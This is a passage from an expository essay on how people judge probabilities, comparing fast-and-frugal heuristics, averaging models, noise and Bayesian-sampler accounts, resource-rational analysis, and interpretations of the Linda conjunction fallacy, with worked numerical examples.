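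Either of two changes would make take-the-best right to choose Arden. If the football cue had a validity of 0.95, it would favour Arden by 19 to 1, and the two weaker cues together could not overturn it. Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved in 2006 that if the cues are independent and each outweighs all the later ones combined, no method does better than take-the-best. Alternatively, the two weaker cues could be redundant. If almost every city with an airport also has a university, knowing about the university adds almost no information, and the odds are about 9 to 4 for Arden.

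The recognition heuristic is simpler still. A person who has heard of only one of two things infers that it scores higher. Someone who knew little about tennis in 2003 might have heard of Andy Roddick but not of Tommy Robredo, and so would have correctly predicted that Roddick would win their match at Wimbledon. The heuristic does better than guessing when its recognition validity, the share of such inferences that are correct, is above one half.

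People who judge by recognition can do better when they know less. Ten cities form 45 pairs, and the task is to pick the larger city in each. Someone who has heard of all ten, and whose knowledge is right 60% of the time, can expect to get 27 pairs right. Someone who has heard of only five recognises one city in 25 of the pairs, both in 10 and neither in 10. If the recognised city is the larger one 80% of the time, this person can expect to get 20 of the 25 right by recognition, 6 of the 10 by knowledge and 5 of the 10 by guessing, a total of 31. The advantage depends on recognition being more accurate than knowledge, and on the accuracy of each staying the same as people learn more names.

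There is fairly good evidence that people use recognition in their judgements. Recognising a Swiss city is a valid cue to its population (validity 0.86) but useless for judging its distance from Interlaken (0.51). Rüdiger Pohl found that 89% of participants relied on recognition for population and 54% for distance. Richter and Späth asked German volunteers which was larger, an American city they knew to have no international airport or one they had never heard of. Most chose the familiar city in at least 31 of 32 comparisons, although they had learned that large cities usually have an airport.

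The evidence for take-the-best is more contested. In one experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, people followed its search, stopping and decision rules in 75%, 80% and 89% of the possible cases, but only a third kept to all three consistently. Newell later described the evidence for the heuristic as elusive. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that a fair test has to compare how well take-the-best and other procedures predict people's choices. Bergert and Nosofsky compared it with a model that adds up all the cues in 2007, and concluded that the great majority of their participants used take-the-best.

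### Why ignoring information can help

One would expect a procedure that skips most of the facts to save effort and lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a bolder claim. Even when information is free and time unlimited, using less of it can give better predictions, and on average take-the-best did predict better than a standard statistical method across 20 real data sets. They explain this by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

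total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the average temperature on a certain date is 20 degrees, and three people estimate it, each from a different small set of past records. They get 14, 20 and 26 with a flexible method, and 17, 18 and 19 with a simple one.

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. The flexible method has no bias, and the simple one is on average 2 degrees too low. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and it measures how much they differ from one sample to another. It is 24 for the flexible method and 0.67 for the simple one. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 24 for the flexible method and 4 + 0.67 = 4.67 for the simple one. The simple method is therefore much more accurate despite its bias. Noise is error that no method can remove, such as the difference between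 this year's weather and the average, and it adds the same amount to both.

Averaging predictions over many samples would remove the variance, but a person who has seen one sample and must make one prediction cannot average. Variance then adds to the expected squared error just as squared bias does.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They fitted polynomials, which can bend more often the higher their degree, to samples of 30 days. The more flexible the curve, the better it matched those 30 days. But a degree-4 curve was best at predicting other days, and more flexible ones did worse because they also fitted chance variation in the sample. To measure the two kinds of error separately, they then made up a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve cannot match it and so is always biased. It still predicted better than a degree-10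 curve, which was right on average but changed a great deal from sample to sample.

Cues raise the same difficulty. To weigh them all correctly, a person has to estimate how far each pair overlaps. Four cues form six pairs and nine form 36, but the person has only the same few cities from which to estimate them all. Take-the-best ignores the overlaps, so it avoids these estimation errors.

To test whether take-the-best gains its advantage by ignoring overlaps between cues, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a variant that takes them into account. After using the football cue, for example, the variant recalculates the validity of the remaining cues from only the pairs of cities that football left undecided. They ran both in two artificial environments. Take-the-best predicted better in the one where the cues were all closely tied to the right answer, and so to each other. The variant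 predicted better in the other, where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the later ones. Almost all of the difference in both environments came from variance.

A dominant cue makes take-the-best correct in principle, but doesn't guarantee that it will outperform other methods when people have to learn the order of the cues from a few cases. Redundant cues and small or noisy samples are better reasons to expect it to do so. As a sample grows, variance shrinks but bias doesn't, so a flexible method has more chance of catching up.

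### From choices to probabilities

Even if all of this is right, it has little bearing on most of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, because take-the-best only picks a city, while the experiments required people to judge probabilities. A person who used take-the-best could report the validity of the deciding cue and say there is a 90% chance that Arden is larger. If the cues are independent, the correct figure is 43%. The same problem arose with the bags of chips, where "more red than blue" was a perfect rule for naming the bag but didn't help people price the ticket.

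The distinction between risk and uncertainty does not excuse the answers about Linda either. Nobody knows how many women like her work in banks, but the conjunction rule holds under uncertainty as well as under risk.

Some versions of the Linda problem were plain choices, and these are the hardest for Gigerenzer to defend. In the version with a $10 bet, most students chose "feminist bank teller", although that bet cannot win unless the bet on "bank teller" wins too. The combined bet doesn't win more often in any environment, so nobody can defend the choice by saying the heuristic was in the wrong environment, as a defender of take-the-best can say of any failure.

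The heuristic's record with cities does not excuse the conjunction fallacy. Defending the fallacy would require showing that the procedure behind it is a good way to estimate probabilities.

### Adding where the rules multiply

Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman, psychologists at Uppsala University, argued in *Probability Theory, Not the Very Guide of Life* (2009) that people tend to add where probability rules require them to multiply, usually by taking a weighted average. If A and B are independent, for example, the probability of both is P(A) × P(B), and Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. They argued that people lose little accuracy by adding when they know the probabilities only roughly.

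Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, give the average as

estimate of "A and B" = 0.8 × the smaller probability + 0.2 × the larger.

If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 90% chance that she is a feminist, the estimate for both is 4 + 18 = 22%. It is higher than the 5% for "bank teller", so it breaks the conjunction rule. Resemblance may well supply the 5% and the 90%, but on this account the error comes from averaging them. (Random error is a rival explanation of the same answers.)

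In *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) suggest that people add rather than multiply because they take in one piece of information at a time and adjust a running estimate after each. This suits addition, because adding 0.1 is the same step whatever the estimate is. Multiplying by 0.1 lowers an estimate of 0.9 by 0.81 but an estimate of 0.5 by only 0.45, so the size of the step depends on the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky had suspected that people made fixed adjustments in Edwards's experiments with chips.

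If multiplication is the obstacle, people should do better when logarithms turn the same problem into addition. Suppose 2% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who don't. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 98 by the likelihood ratio of 12 gives odds of 24 to 98 after a positive test, a probability of about 20%. In base-10 logarithms, the same calculation is −1.69 + 1.08 = −0.61.

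In *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, Juslin (2015) describes an experiment in which 30 people solved problems like this one, some with ordinary probabilities, some with odds and some with logarithms of odds. Half of them were also taught how to do the calculation. Those who used probabilities still did badly after the lesson, and their answers looked more like sums than products. The typical answers of those who used logarithms and had the lesson agreed perfectly with Bayes' theorem. The groups were small, and Juslin concedes that the results show how well people can calculate but not whether they know what to calculate. Still, resemblance alone would not explain why changing the arithmetic makes so much difference.

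The 2009 paper's main evidence about accuracy comes from computer simulations that applied both rules to rough estimates of two probabilities and compared the results with the true probability of both events happening. The averages correlated with the truth as well as the products did, and a weight of about 0.8 on the smaller probability worked best however rough the estimates were.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A traveller can fly via Oslo or via Rome, and either way has to make two connections. The chances of making them are 50% and 60% via Oslo, and 30% and 80% via Rome.

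| | Via Oslo | Via Rome |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of making both | 30% | 24% |
| Weighted average | 52% | 40% |

Oslo is better, and both rules put it first. Suppose the traveller's figure for each connection is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, which makes 16 possible combinations of errors. Multiplying puts Oslo first in 11 of them and ties in one, while averaging puts Oslo first in 12 and ties in one. The rules disagree only when the traveller believes the chances are 60% and 50% via Oslo and 40% and 90% via Rome. Multiplying then favours Rome, with 36% to Oslo's 30%, but averaging favours Oslo, with 52% to Rome's 50%.

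With other numbers, multiplying works better than averaging. If the chances were exactly 50% and 50% on one route and 20% and 90% on the other, the first route would be better, with an overall chance of 25% against 18%, but averaging would choose the second. The simulations matter because they cover many such cases.

A wrong rule can compete with multiplying because multiplying is right only for true probabilities. Someone who has missed a connection on all three attempts might put the chance of making it at zero, and multiplying would then put the chance of completing the whole journey at zero, however easy the other connection. The best estimate allows for the fact that such an extreme figure may be partly bad luck. Sundh and Denrell (2020) showed in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that two flat surfaces come close to this best estimate, and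 that the weighted average consists of two such surfaces, which meet where the two probabilities are equal.

They also found that the trade-off between bias and variance does not fully explain why averaging does so well. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best succeeds by ignoring information. Averaging uses both probabilities, and Sundh and Denrell suggest that it works because it gives them suitable weights.

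The simulations support averaging as a way to rank events, but it is much worse for estimating their probabilities. It gave 52% for a journey with a 30% chance. The same difference appears when people learn the probabilities themselves. In the first experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, 29 students watched marbles come out of five boxes and then estimated the chance of drawing particular pairs. The students whose answers fitted averaging ranked the pairs about as well as those whose answers fitted multiplication. But the group's estimates for pairs were on average 17 or 18 percentage points too high, and more practice did not bring them down. In a second experiment, students who could see their own estimates for the single boxes overestimated the pairs by about 8 points, compared with 20 for students who had to remember them.

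Averaging probabilities therefore does little harm when people only need to rank them, but more when people stake money on the exact values. Juslin cites studies in which gamblers who had bet on football regularly for ten years or more were extremely accurate at turning single odds into probabilities, and even allowed for the bookmaker's profit. Yet when the researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the gamblers thought the combined bet was more probable and were willing to pay more for it.

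## The view that people follow probability rules with noisy or few samples

Kahneman and Tversky, Gigerenzer's group and Juslin's group all accept that people judge by something other than the rules of probability. Costello and Watts reject this. They write that "biases do not imply heuristics", because random mistakes can also bias the answers of a correct procedure.

### Counting with mistakes

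Suppose someone judges the probability of an event A by going through m remembered cases, each marked to show whether A happened. The person counts the cases marked as A and divides by m, as a statistician would to estimate a proportion. But the person misreads each mark with probability d, which is less than one half and is the same whether or not A happened.

If the true share of A is P, the person correctly counts a share 1 − d of the real cases and wrongly counts a share d of the others. On average, then,

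estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The earlier example of a forgetful person counting rainy days used P = 0.05 and d = 0.1. If d is 0.25, the rate Costello and Watts used in their simulations, then in every 100 days the person on average correctly counts 3.75 of the 5 rainy days and wrongly counts 23.75 of the 95 dry ones. This gives an estimate of 27.5% for something that happens 5% of the time.

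People may count imagined cases as well as remembered ones. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, point to evidence that remembering the past and imagining the future are very similar mental processes, so a person could judge a new event by imagining several ways things might turn out and counting those that include it. Their d covers every kind of random error, whether from recall, counting or the setting.

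People don't need to know any formula for this to work. Costello and Watts suppose that the counting is fast, automatic and unconscious, and that it follows the rules of probability because any correct count does. Deliberate thought intervenes only occasionally. A participant in one of Costello's earlier betting experiments knew that a single event is always a better bet than a combination that includes it, but admitted that "sometimes I'm really drawn to the double one".

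### Four biases from one error rate

The average estimate differs from the true probability P by d(1 − 2P). This error is zero when P is one half and grows as P approaches 0 or 1. With d = 0.25, true probabilities of 5%, 20%, 80% and 95% become average estimates of 27.5%, 35%, 65% and 72.5%. This pattern, called conservatism, fits a study in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones.

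The model needs a further step to explain Edwards's conservatism, which concerned how people revise their opinions. In the 2018 version, someone facing the two bags of chips imagines drawing many samples from each bag and counts how often they match the sample on the table. Misreading the imagined chips makes the bags look more alike. With d = 0.25, a bag that is 70% red looks 60% red, and one that is 30% red looks 40% red. Each red chip then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when it should multiply them by 7/3. Two chips therefore shift the odds about as much as one should, which is the lower end of the range Edwards reported. After 8 reds and 4 blues, the judged probability is about 84%, against a correct 97%. The model would need a d of about 0.37 to produce the 70% that people typically gave.

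Like Edwards's own explanation, this extension cannot account for people who find a sample of 5 to 1 more convincing than one of 40 to 20.

Subadditivity follows because each separate estimate adds another d. For the car that will not start, suppose the true chances are 40% for the battery, 30% for the fuel and 30% for the starter motor. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 42%, 34% and 34%, which add up to 110%. In general, if n events exclude one another and together make up event A, their average estimates add up to (1 − 2d)P(A) + nd. The average estimate for A itself is (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, so the parts exceed the whole by (n − 1)d.

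An event and its complement escape this. Their average estimates are (1 − 2d)P + d and (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d, which add up to exactly 1. In the example, people would on average say 42% for the battery and 58% for anything else. (Some experiments have found sums above 1, as Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, point out.)

Support theory predicts the same pattern, but the noise model also requires each extra part to add the same amount, whatever the parts are. The noise model can't explain any change in judgement that comes from a longer description of the same event. "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" covers the same cases as "Joe will fly to Miami", so the counts should agree on average.

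The conjunction fallacy needs a different argument, because the average estimate for "A and B" can never exceed the average estimate for A if d is the same for both. Single estimates vary around their averages, however, so an estimate for "A and B" can sometimes exceed an estimate for A. Costello and Watts assume that a combination has its own mark, which the person can misread independently of the mark for A. If people instead read the marks for A and B once and worked out the combination from them, they could never count more cases of "A and B" than of A.

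Suppose that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With d = 0.25 the average estimates are 27.5% and 27%. The variance of a single estimate is d(1 − d)/m, so with 100 remembered cases an estimate typically lands about 4 points from its average. That is much more than the half point between the two averages, and the estimate for the combination comes out higher about 44% of the time. If the true figures were 50% and 20%, the averages would be 15 points apart and the fallacy would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference between the averages is

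(1 − 2d) × [P(A) − P(A and B)],

so the fallacy should be commonest when A is unlikely, B is likely and most cases of A are also cases of B. Linda's problem has all of these features.

The predicted rate of conjunction errors cannot go above 50%. It is highest when the two probabilities are equal, because each estimate is then as likely as the other to be the higher one. Tversky and Kahneman found rates of 85% or more. Costello and Watts answer that peculiarities of the Linda problem inflate those figures, and that experiments without them mostly find rates of 50% or less. They add that the limit comes from their simplifying assumption that people misread combinations no more often than single events.

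They later gave up this assumption because, they argued, more can go wrong in judging a combination. If d is 0.25 for "bank teller" but 0.30 for "feminist bank teller", the averages become 27.5% and 31.6%, and the combination gets the higher estimate about 72% of the time. The change also allows group averages to break the conjunction rule, as they did when Tversky and Kahneman gave the two statements to different people.

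But extra noise for combinations also predicts the fallacy in a case where almost nobody committed it. Without the description, perhaps 1% of 31-year-old women are feminist bank tellers. The same error rates would then give an average estimate of 30.4%, still above the 27.5% for bank tellers, so most people should commit the fallacy about a woman they know nothing about. Defenders of the model would have to say that people relied on deliberate thought in that case, or that they misread less.

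Nilsson and Juslin prefer to explain the fallacy by averaging, which would produce it even without random error. On that account random error occasionally hides the fallacy, whereas in the noise model the fallacy would not occur without it. The two accounts therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether people with more erratic estimates should commit the fallacy more or less often. The noise model also implies that the errors should cancel out entirely in certain sums of estimates, and its authors have tested this prediction most.

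### Hedging a small sample

In the noise model, the errors are not useful. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) predicts the same average answers for a person who reads every case correctly but has only a few cases.

Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which people throw balls at coconuts. Someone wonders how likely a throw is to hit, and remembers or imagines a single throw that hits. The share of hits is one out of one, but it would be rash to conclude that every throw will hit. Large samples would solve the problem, but Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, calculated that it takes more than 25,000 cases to be nearly certain of a probability to within two percentage points.

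A Bayesian starts from an opinion about which probabilities are plausible and revises it with each case. Zhu and colleagues use a family of starting opinions, the symmetric beta distributions, that favour neither the event nor its absence. A single number β sets their strength. If N mental samples include S successes, the average of the revised opinion is

judgement = (S + β) / (N + 2β).

This amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. With β = 1, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start, one hit in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. As β approaches 0, the judgement approaches the observed share of successes. Using that share as the judgement therefore also implies an extreme starting opinion, that everything is either certain or impossible.

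The average judgement follows from the fact that N samples contain NP successes on average:

average judgement = [N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β).

If d = β/(N + 2β), then N/(N + 2β) is 1 − 2d, and the average judgement is (1 − 2d)P + d, as in the noise model. With two samples and β = 1, d is 0.25, and an event with a probability of 5% again gets an average judgement of 27.5%. Someone who remembers two cases perfectly and hedges will on average give the same answers as someone who misreads a quarter of the cases in a large memory. The sampling model therefore also predicts conservatism, subadditivity and complements that add up to 1.

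The match means that a d of 0.25 requires N to equal 2β. If β is at most 1, as Zhu and colleagues assume when they fit the model to data, people would use no more than two samples. When they estimated β from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", they got 0.27. With that value, a single sample gives a d of only about 0.18, and more samples make d smaller.

Zhu and colleagues suppose that people draw fewer samples in the same time when judging a combination, because each sample needs two checks, and that they therefore hedge more. If β = 1 and people draw four samples for "bank teller" and two for "feminist bank teller", with true probabilities of 5% and 4%, the average judgements are 20% and 27%, and the combination is judged more likely in 83% of pairs. I chose these figures to show that the model can produce a rate as high as Tversky and Kahneman's.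 They are not evidence that people actually draw these numbers of samples.

The conjunction fallacy is harder to explain when people only have to choose the more probable statement. They could use the same samples for both statements, and would then never find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Yet the fallacy is more common in choices than in numerical estimates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples and so draw new ones for each statement, and that they may draw fewer when they do not have to give a number.

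### What hedging gains and what it costs

Hedging makes the average judgement wrong, but usually brings a single judgement closer to the truth. Gigerenzer and Brighton's division of error into bias and variance explains this. Suppose the true probability is 30% and a person has two samples. The unhedged share of successes is right on average, but it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and its average squared error is 0.105. The hedged judgement, with β = 1, can only be 25%, 50% or 75%. It is 10 points too high on average, which adds 0.01 to the average squared error, and its variance adds 0.026, for a total of 0.036.

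How much hedging helps depends on the true probabilities. With two samples and β = 1, hedging is more accurate than the plain share for true probabilities between about 11% and 89%. If all true probabilities are equally common, it halves the average squared error, from 0.083 to 0.042. For an event with a probability of 5%, the plain share is better, with an average squared error of 0.024 against 0.057. Someone who mostly judges very rare events should therefore hedge much less.

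The price is coherence. After one remembered throw that hit the coconut and knocked it off, the hedged judgements with β = 1 are:

| Event | Plain share | Hedged judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The ball hits | 100% | 67% |
| It hits and knocks the coconut off | 100% | 67% |
| It hits and the coconut stays on | 0% | 33% |

A hit must either knock the coconut off or leave it there, so the last two rows should add up to the first. The plain shares do, and the hedged judgements do not. Zhu and colleagues think this is a small loss. People are unlikely to recall the same throws for each question, so even plain shares would usually contradict one another on any given occasion, and would be coherent only on average. On their view, a person who could not have had coherent judgements anyway gives up coherence on average and gets more accurate ones in return. (How much harm incoherence does is a separate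 matter.)

Hedged judgements can still follow the probability rules, however. If "hits and knocks it off" and "hits and stays on" each got half an imaginary success, and "hits" got a whole one, the judgements would be 50%, 17% and 67%, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a scheme exists and takes no more effort to calculate. In their model, judgements break the rules because people hedge every question by the same amount. They suggest that people do so because it is often unclear whether a question is about a simple event or a combination. For example, "success" at the coconut shy could mean only that the coconut falls, or also that it does not break.

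In this model, each judgement is a proper Bayesian estimate from its own prior, but the priors for different questions contradict one another, so the judgements together can break the rules of probability. The assumption that priors contradict one another is the least well supported part of the theory, and the theory needs it to explain conjunction fallacies.

### Where the two models differ

The noise model and the Bayesian Sampler differ in how they explain judgements of conditional probability, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. In the noise model, a person counts the days that seem both frosty and icy and divides by the number that seem frosty, but may misread whether any given day was frosty or icy. In the Bayesian Sampler, the person thinks only of frosty days and moves the share that are icy toward 50%, as they would when judging any other event.

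Suppose 10 days in 100 are frosty, 10 are icy and 8 are both, so the true chance of ice on a frosty day is 80%. With d = 0.25, the Bayesian Sampler gives an average judgement of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25, or 65%. In the noise model, the person counts 7.5 of the 10 frosty days as frosty, but also 22.5 of the other 90. Three-quarters of the days counted as frosty were therefore not frosty, and few of those had ice, so the average judgement is only about 36%. The two models' predictions differ most for events that are closely linked and both rare or both common, which is why Zhu and colleagues chose icy and frosty weather for one of their experiments.

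They also differ in how answers scatter. For example, two people might each judge an event with a true probability of 5% from two samples. One misreads each sample with probability 0.25, and the other reads both correctly but hedges with β = 1.

| Successes counted | Answer in the noise model | Chance | Answer in the Bayesian Sampler | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
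| 2 | 100% | 8% | 75% | under 1% |

The noise model and the Bayesian Sampler both give an average estimate of 27.5%. But the Bayesian Sampler's hedging rules out extreme answers, which remain possible when samples are randomly misread. According to Castillo and colleagues, the models differ in when the correction happens, since the noise model changes the samples as they come in, whereas the Bayesian Sampler changes the estimate after the samples are counted.

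Neither version fits people's answers well with two samples, because two samples allow only three different estimates and people give many more. Zhu and colleagues reply that turning a count of samples into an estimate adds noise, and that people may give less weight to samples that resemble one another. They also grant that people sometimes answer without sampling. For example, someone who knows that water and H₂O are the same thing will say that one is certain given the other, which a hedged estimate from samples could not produce.

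### Samples that lead to one another

Both models treat mental samples as independent draws, but one thought usually leads to a related one. People naming animals, for instance, tend to go from one animal to a similar one. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) build this into the Bayesian Sampler using a statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The person holds one possibility in mind and moves to a nearby one, more readily if it is more probable. This only requires comparing the two possibilities, not working out the probability of every one.

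The same samples can also account for choices, confidence and response times. Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and a person has to judge whether there were more than 25. If their successive guesses are 27, 24, 26 and 28, they have three samples for "more" and one for "fewer". In the model, people choose as soon as one answer leads by a set number of samples. If the required lead is two, this person stops at the fourth sample and wrongly answers "more". With β = 1, their confidence is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Each sample takes time, and close questions take longer to answer because they tend to need more samples.

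Related samples also explain why listing examples in a description can raise or lower an estimate, which the noise model could not. Likely examples start the search among cases that are easy to find, which raises the estimate, while unlikely examples start it where such cases are few, which lowers it. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Noise in Cognition* and argue that much of the variability in human behaviour comes from this kind of search, and that randomness helps the mind explore possibilities it would otherwise miss.

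### How close this is to a heuristic

None of these researchers defends the answers as accurate, since a judgement of 27.5% for something that happens 5% of the time is wrong however the person reached it. Their claim is about the process, and it is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's view than it looks. Judging by the cases that come to mind is close to availability, and Zhu and colleagues say that their approach incorporates availability, because anything that makes cases easier to recall also affects which ones a person samples. Availability concerns errors in which cases come to mind, and the newer models add errors that arise even when the cases are perfectly representative.

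The two kinds of error could easily occur together, but Costello and Watts claim that only random error distorted people's estimates in their experiments.

Their original model covers only unconditional probabilities, and they say it does not explain base-rate neglect. The Bayesian Sampler also applies to conditional probabilities, but hedging alone cannot explain the engineers and lawyers result. The strongest hedging the model allows, with one sample and β = 1, would shrink the 34-point gap that Bayes' theorem requires between the two groups to about 11 points, but the actual gap was 5.

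### The best use of limited thinking

Zhu and colleagues take a small number of samples as given and ask how to make the most of them. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) ask the same question about thinking as a whole. They borrow the standard of bounded optimality from artificial intelligence. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. For people, the machine is the brain, and the best strategy is the one that makes the best use of its limited time and capacity.

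Unlike the standard Kahneman and Tversky used, this one does not count people as wrong merely for lacking time or memory that no human has. Lieder and Griffiths also object that the theory of heuristics lacks a precise account of the limits people face. Researchers have now proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use on a new problem. Gigerenzer's group shares the interest in limits and environments, which both sides trace to Simon, but Lieder and Griffiths want to derive the strategy by working out the optimum.

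One could derive the number of mental samples in this way. If all true probabilities are equally common and β = 1, the average squared error of a judgement from N samples is 1/(6(N + 2)). It falls from 0.083 with no samples to 0.056 with one, 0.042 with two, 0.033 with three, 0.028 with four and 0.024 with five. Suppose a sample is worth the time and effort only if it reduces this error by at least 0.005. The fourth sample reduces it by 0.0056 and is worth drawing, but the fifth reduces it by only 0.004 and is not. A person who stops at four will be too conservative, but will still be making the best use of their time and effort.

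In resource-rational analysis, the best strategy need not involve probabilities. If looking up each fact about a city takes effort, take-the-best could be the resource-rational choice even where a full Bayesian calculation would be more accurate. The noise account, by contrast, holds that the mental process itself uses the rules of probability. Lieder and Griffiths can accept a heuristic, a sampler or an exact calculation, as long as it is the best the brain can do.

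That flexibility makes the cost of thinking the crucial assumption. If each sample in the example cost 0.01, the best number would be two, and if it cost 0.03, the best number would be none. A researcher who chooses the cost after seeing the errors can make almost any amount of carelessness look optimal, so the analysis explains an error only if the cost is set independently of that error.

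## Whether the Linda answer is a mistake

Everyone in this dispute accepts the conjunction rule as mathematics, but Gigerenzer and others deny that people who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" are contradicting it. They argue mostly about how people understood the question, and partly about whether a single case like Linda's can have a probability at all.

### What people take the words to mean

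In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) start from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is telling them something relevant. Anyone who applies the conjunction rule can answer the Linda problem without reading about Linda, so her description is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. But in everyday use "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "credible", and then the description matters. A cooperative listener will therefore choose one of those meanings, and "feminist bank teller" may well be the more plausible story.

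To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain the task to an imaginary person who did not know the word "probability". Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

The paraphrases are weaker support than they seem. The students paraphrased the word after ranking the statements, so they may have been describing what they had just done. A third of the paraphrases were "possibility" or "conceivability", and the ranking is still wrong under those meanings. If it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is at least as possible that she is a bank teller. The ranking is easier to defend if the students took the word to mean "plausible", because a detailed story can be more plausible than a bare one.

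In another experiment, students in Salzburg first said how typical Linda was of each category. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that the students would then have already used the description and would not expect to be asked the same question twice, so they would be more likely to take "probable" in its mathematical sense. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

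Kahneman and Tversky could explain this too, since someone who has just judged resemblance is more likely to notice that the next question is different. Not all the students who improved did so by applying the conjunction rule. Sixteen students who thought aloud after judging typicality ranked the combination last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, and another seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

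People may also misread "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she is not a feminist, because the other option is "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". A café customer who sees "coffee" and "coffee with milk" on a menu similarly takes "coffee" to mean black coffee. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, people who read the option this way are comparing 4 women with 1, and the usual answer is right. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, put the share of people who make this inference at between 20% and 50%.

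Experimenters can block this reading by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" to the list, because "bank teller" would then repeat another option. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, and Wedell and Moro (2008) both did this. The error was less common than in the original experiments, but still common. The misreading therefore explains part of the original rate of 80% to 90%, and researchers who quote that rate as the frequency of the fallacy overstate it.

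Bets address two ways people might misread the Linda question. They might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", or "probable" to mean "plausible". A bet on "bank teller" pays out only if Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist and however plausible the statement sounds. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), used statements that were clearly conjunctions and found the error as often when people bet as when they judged probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004), also worded their bets so that people would not read the single statement as "and not", and still found frequent errors.

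Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that asking students to bet lowered the error rate in Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments. That suggests some students had misunderstood the original question, though more than half still made the error when betting.

The bet on rolls of a green and red die is harder for defenders of the Linda answer to explain, because it includes no personal description that people might assume is relevant. They cite a suggestion by the psychologist Ranald Macdonald that people may have bet on the numbers of greens and reds and ignored their order. The popular choice would then be right, because two greens and four reds in six rolls have a probability of 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls. But the instructions said that the sequence itself had to appear on successive rolls. Gigerenzer had complained that representativeness can explain any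 result after the fact, and a defence that finds a new ambiguity in each problem has the same weakness.

The word "and" is also ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means that both groups were invited, not just colleagues who are also friends. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, argued that reasonable inferences of this kind lie behind the supposed fallacy. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure to check how people understood "and" in two new experiments, and their results contradicted that claim. They counted about a hundred papers on the fallacy since the early 1980s and concluded that researchers have found ways to control for every proposed misreading, but that the effect persists under all of these controls.

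### Counting women like Linda

A question about how many women fit a description leaves less room for misunderstanding than one about probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked students how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students broke the conjunction rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When students were asked to paraphrase "frequency", 54 of their 55 answers were about numbers.

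Tversky and Kahneman had already found such a drop in their health survey. They thought that stating the number of people helps respondents see that one group lies inside another. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer left out the total and asked, "How many of these women are bank tellers?" Only 4 of 25 people broke the rule. They then put the total of 200 women back, said that Linda had been picked from them at random, and asked for the probability that she was a bank teller. With this wording, 16 of 24 people broke the rule.

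So the number of people does not explain the improvement. Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit the change from "probability" to "frequency", though "how many" may also lead people to picture a group, which a question about Linda does not. Part of the improvement comes from asking people to estimate rather than rank. In experiments by Hertwig and Valerie Chase, the error rate was about 30 percentage points lower when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked them, which is almost half of the gap between the usual version and the frequency version.

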